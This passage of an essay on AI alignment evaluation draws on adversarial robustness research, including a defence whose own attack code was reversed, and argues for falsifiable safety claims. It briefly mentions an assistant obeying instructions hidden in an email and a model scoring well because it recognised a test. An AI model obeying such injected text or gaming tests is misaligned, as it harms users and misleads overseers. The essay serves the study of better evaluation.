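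Good values also don't stop other people from exploiting an agent. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* argues that anyone who builds something useful among much more powerful optimisers must put extra effort into securing it, or those optimisers will use it for their own ends. An assistant with excellent values could still obey instructions a thief hid in an email. The worst-case standard is therefore most relevant where something is searching for failures, such as a hostile user or a system in training. Turner's argument is more persuasive about the values of an agent that is already aligned and not under attack.

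### The record of mistaken evaluations

Another lesson from robustness research is that researchers have repeatedly believed their defences worked when they didn't. This lesson holds even if misaligned goals don't resemble adversarial images.

Carlini demonstrated one such mistake in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A paper at a leading security conference had presented a defended classifier with 92 percent accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. When Carlini ran the paper's own attack on some of the images, accuracy rose to 100 percent, although an attack should lower it. He changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5 percent.

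The inventors and the conference's reviewers had missed this even though conditions for finding it were unusually good. Carlini says that people have to find bugs in ordinary software one by one, whereas a gradient search can find a network's failures automatically. Because the defence came with an exact claim and public code, an outsider could see that the result was absurd and refute it. A claim such as "this model has good values" would not have produced a suspicious figure like the defence's 100 percent accuracy.

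This lesson carries over only if the mistakes come from how people evaluate their own work, not from something peculiar to image classifiers. There is some evidence that they do, since Rando and colleagues cite several defences for language models that later proved weaker than their inventors had reported. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test would be a similar case, since its good score would reflect a weakness in the test, as good scores did for defences that only blocked the gradient.

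The errors can also make models look less safe than they are. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, unreliable judges made attacks look more successful than they were. A reader therefore can't correct for vague evaluations by assuming that every model is somewhat worse than its developer reports. Without an exact check, nobody knows how large the error is.

The robustness record supports more careful testing of claims about alignment, but it gives no estimate of how many are false. People know about the broken image defences because the claims made for them were easy to check. If few comparable claims about goals have been refuted, that might be because most of them are right or because nobody can test them properly. The later refutations of language-model defences show that researchers can sometimes expose an error without an agreed perturbation set.

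Alignment researchers can still make their claims easier to refute by stating in advance which situations the claims cover, what counts as a failure and how much effort testers may put in. The developer of the agent that clears disk space might claim that it will not delete the only copy of a file on any of 500 described machines, whatever wording ten testers devise in a week. This claim covers very little of what people mean by good values, and an agent with a bad goal might satisfy it. But each deletion would be easy to check against the list of copies, and a single failure would prove the claim false.
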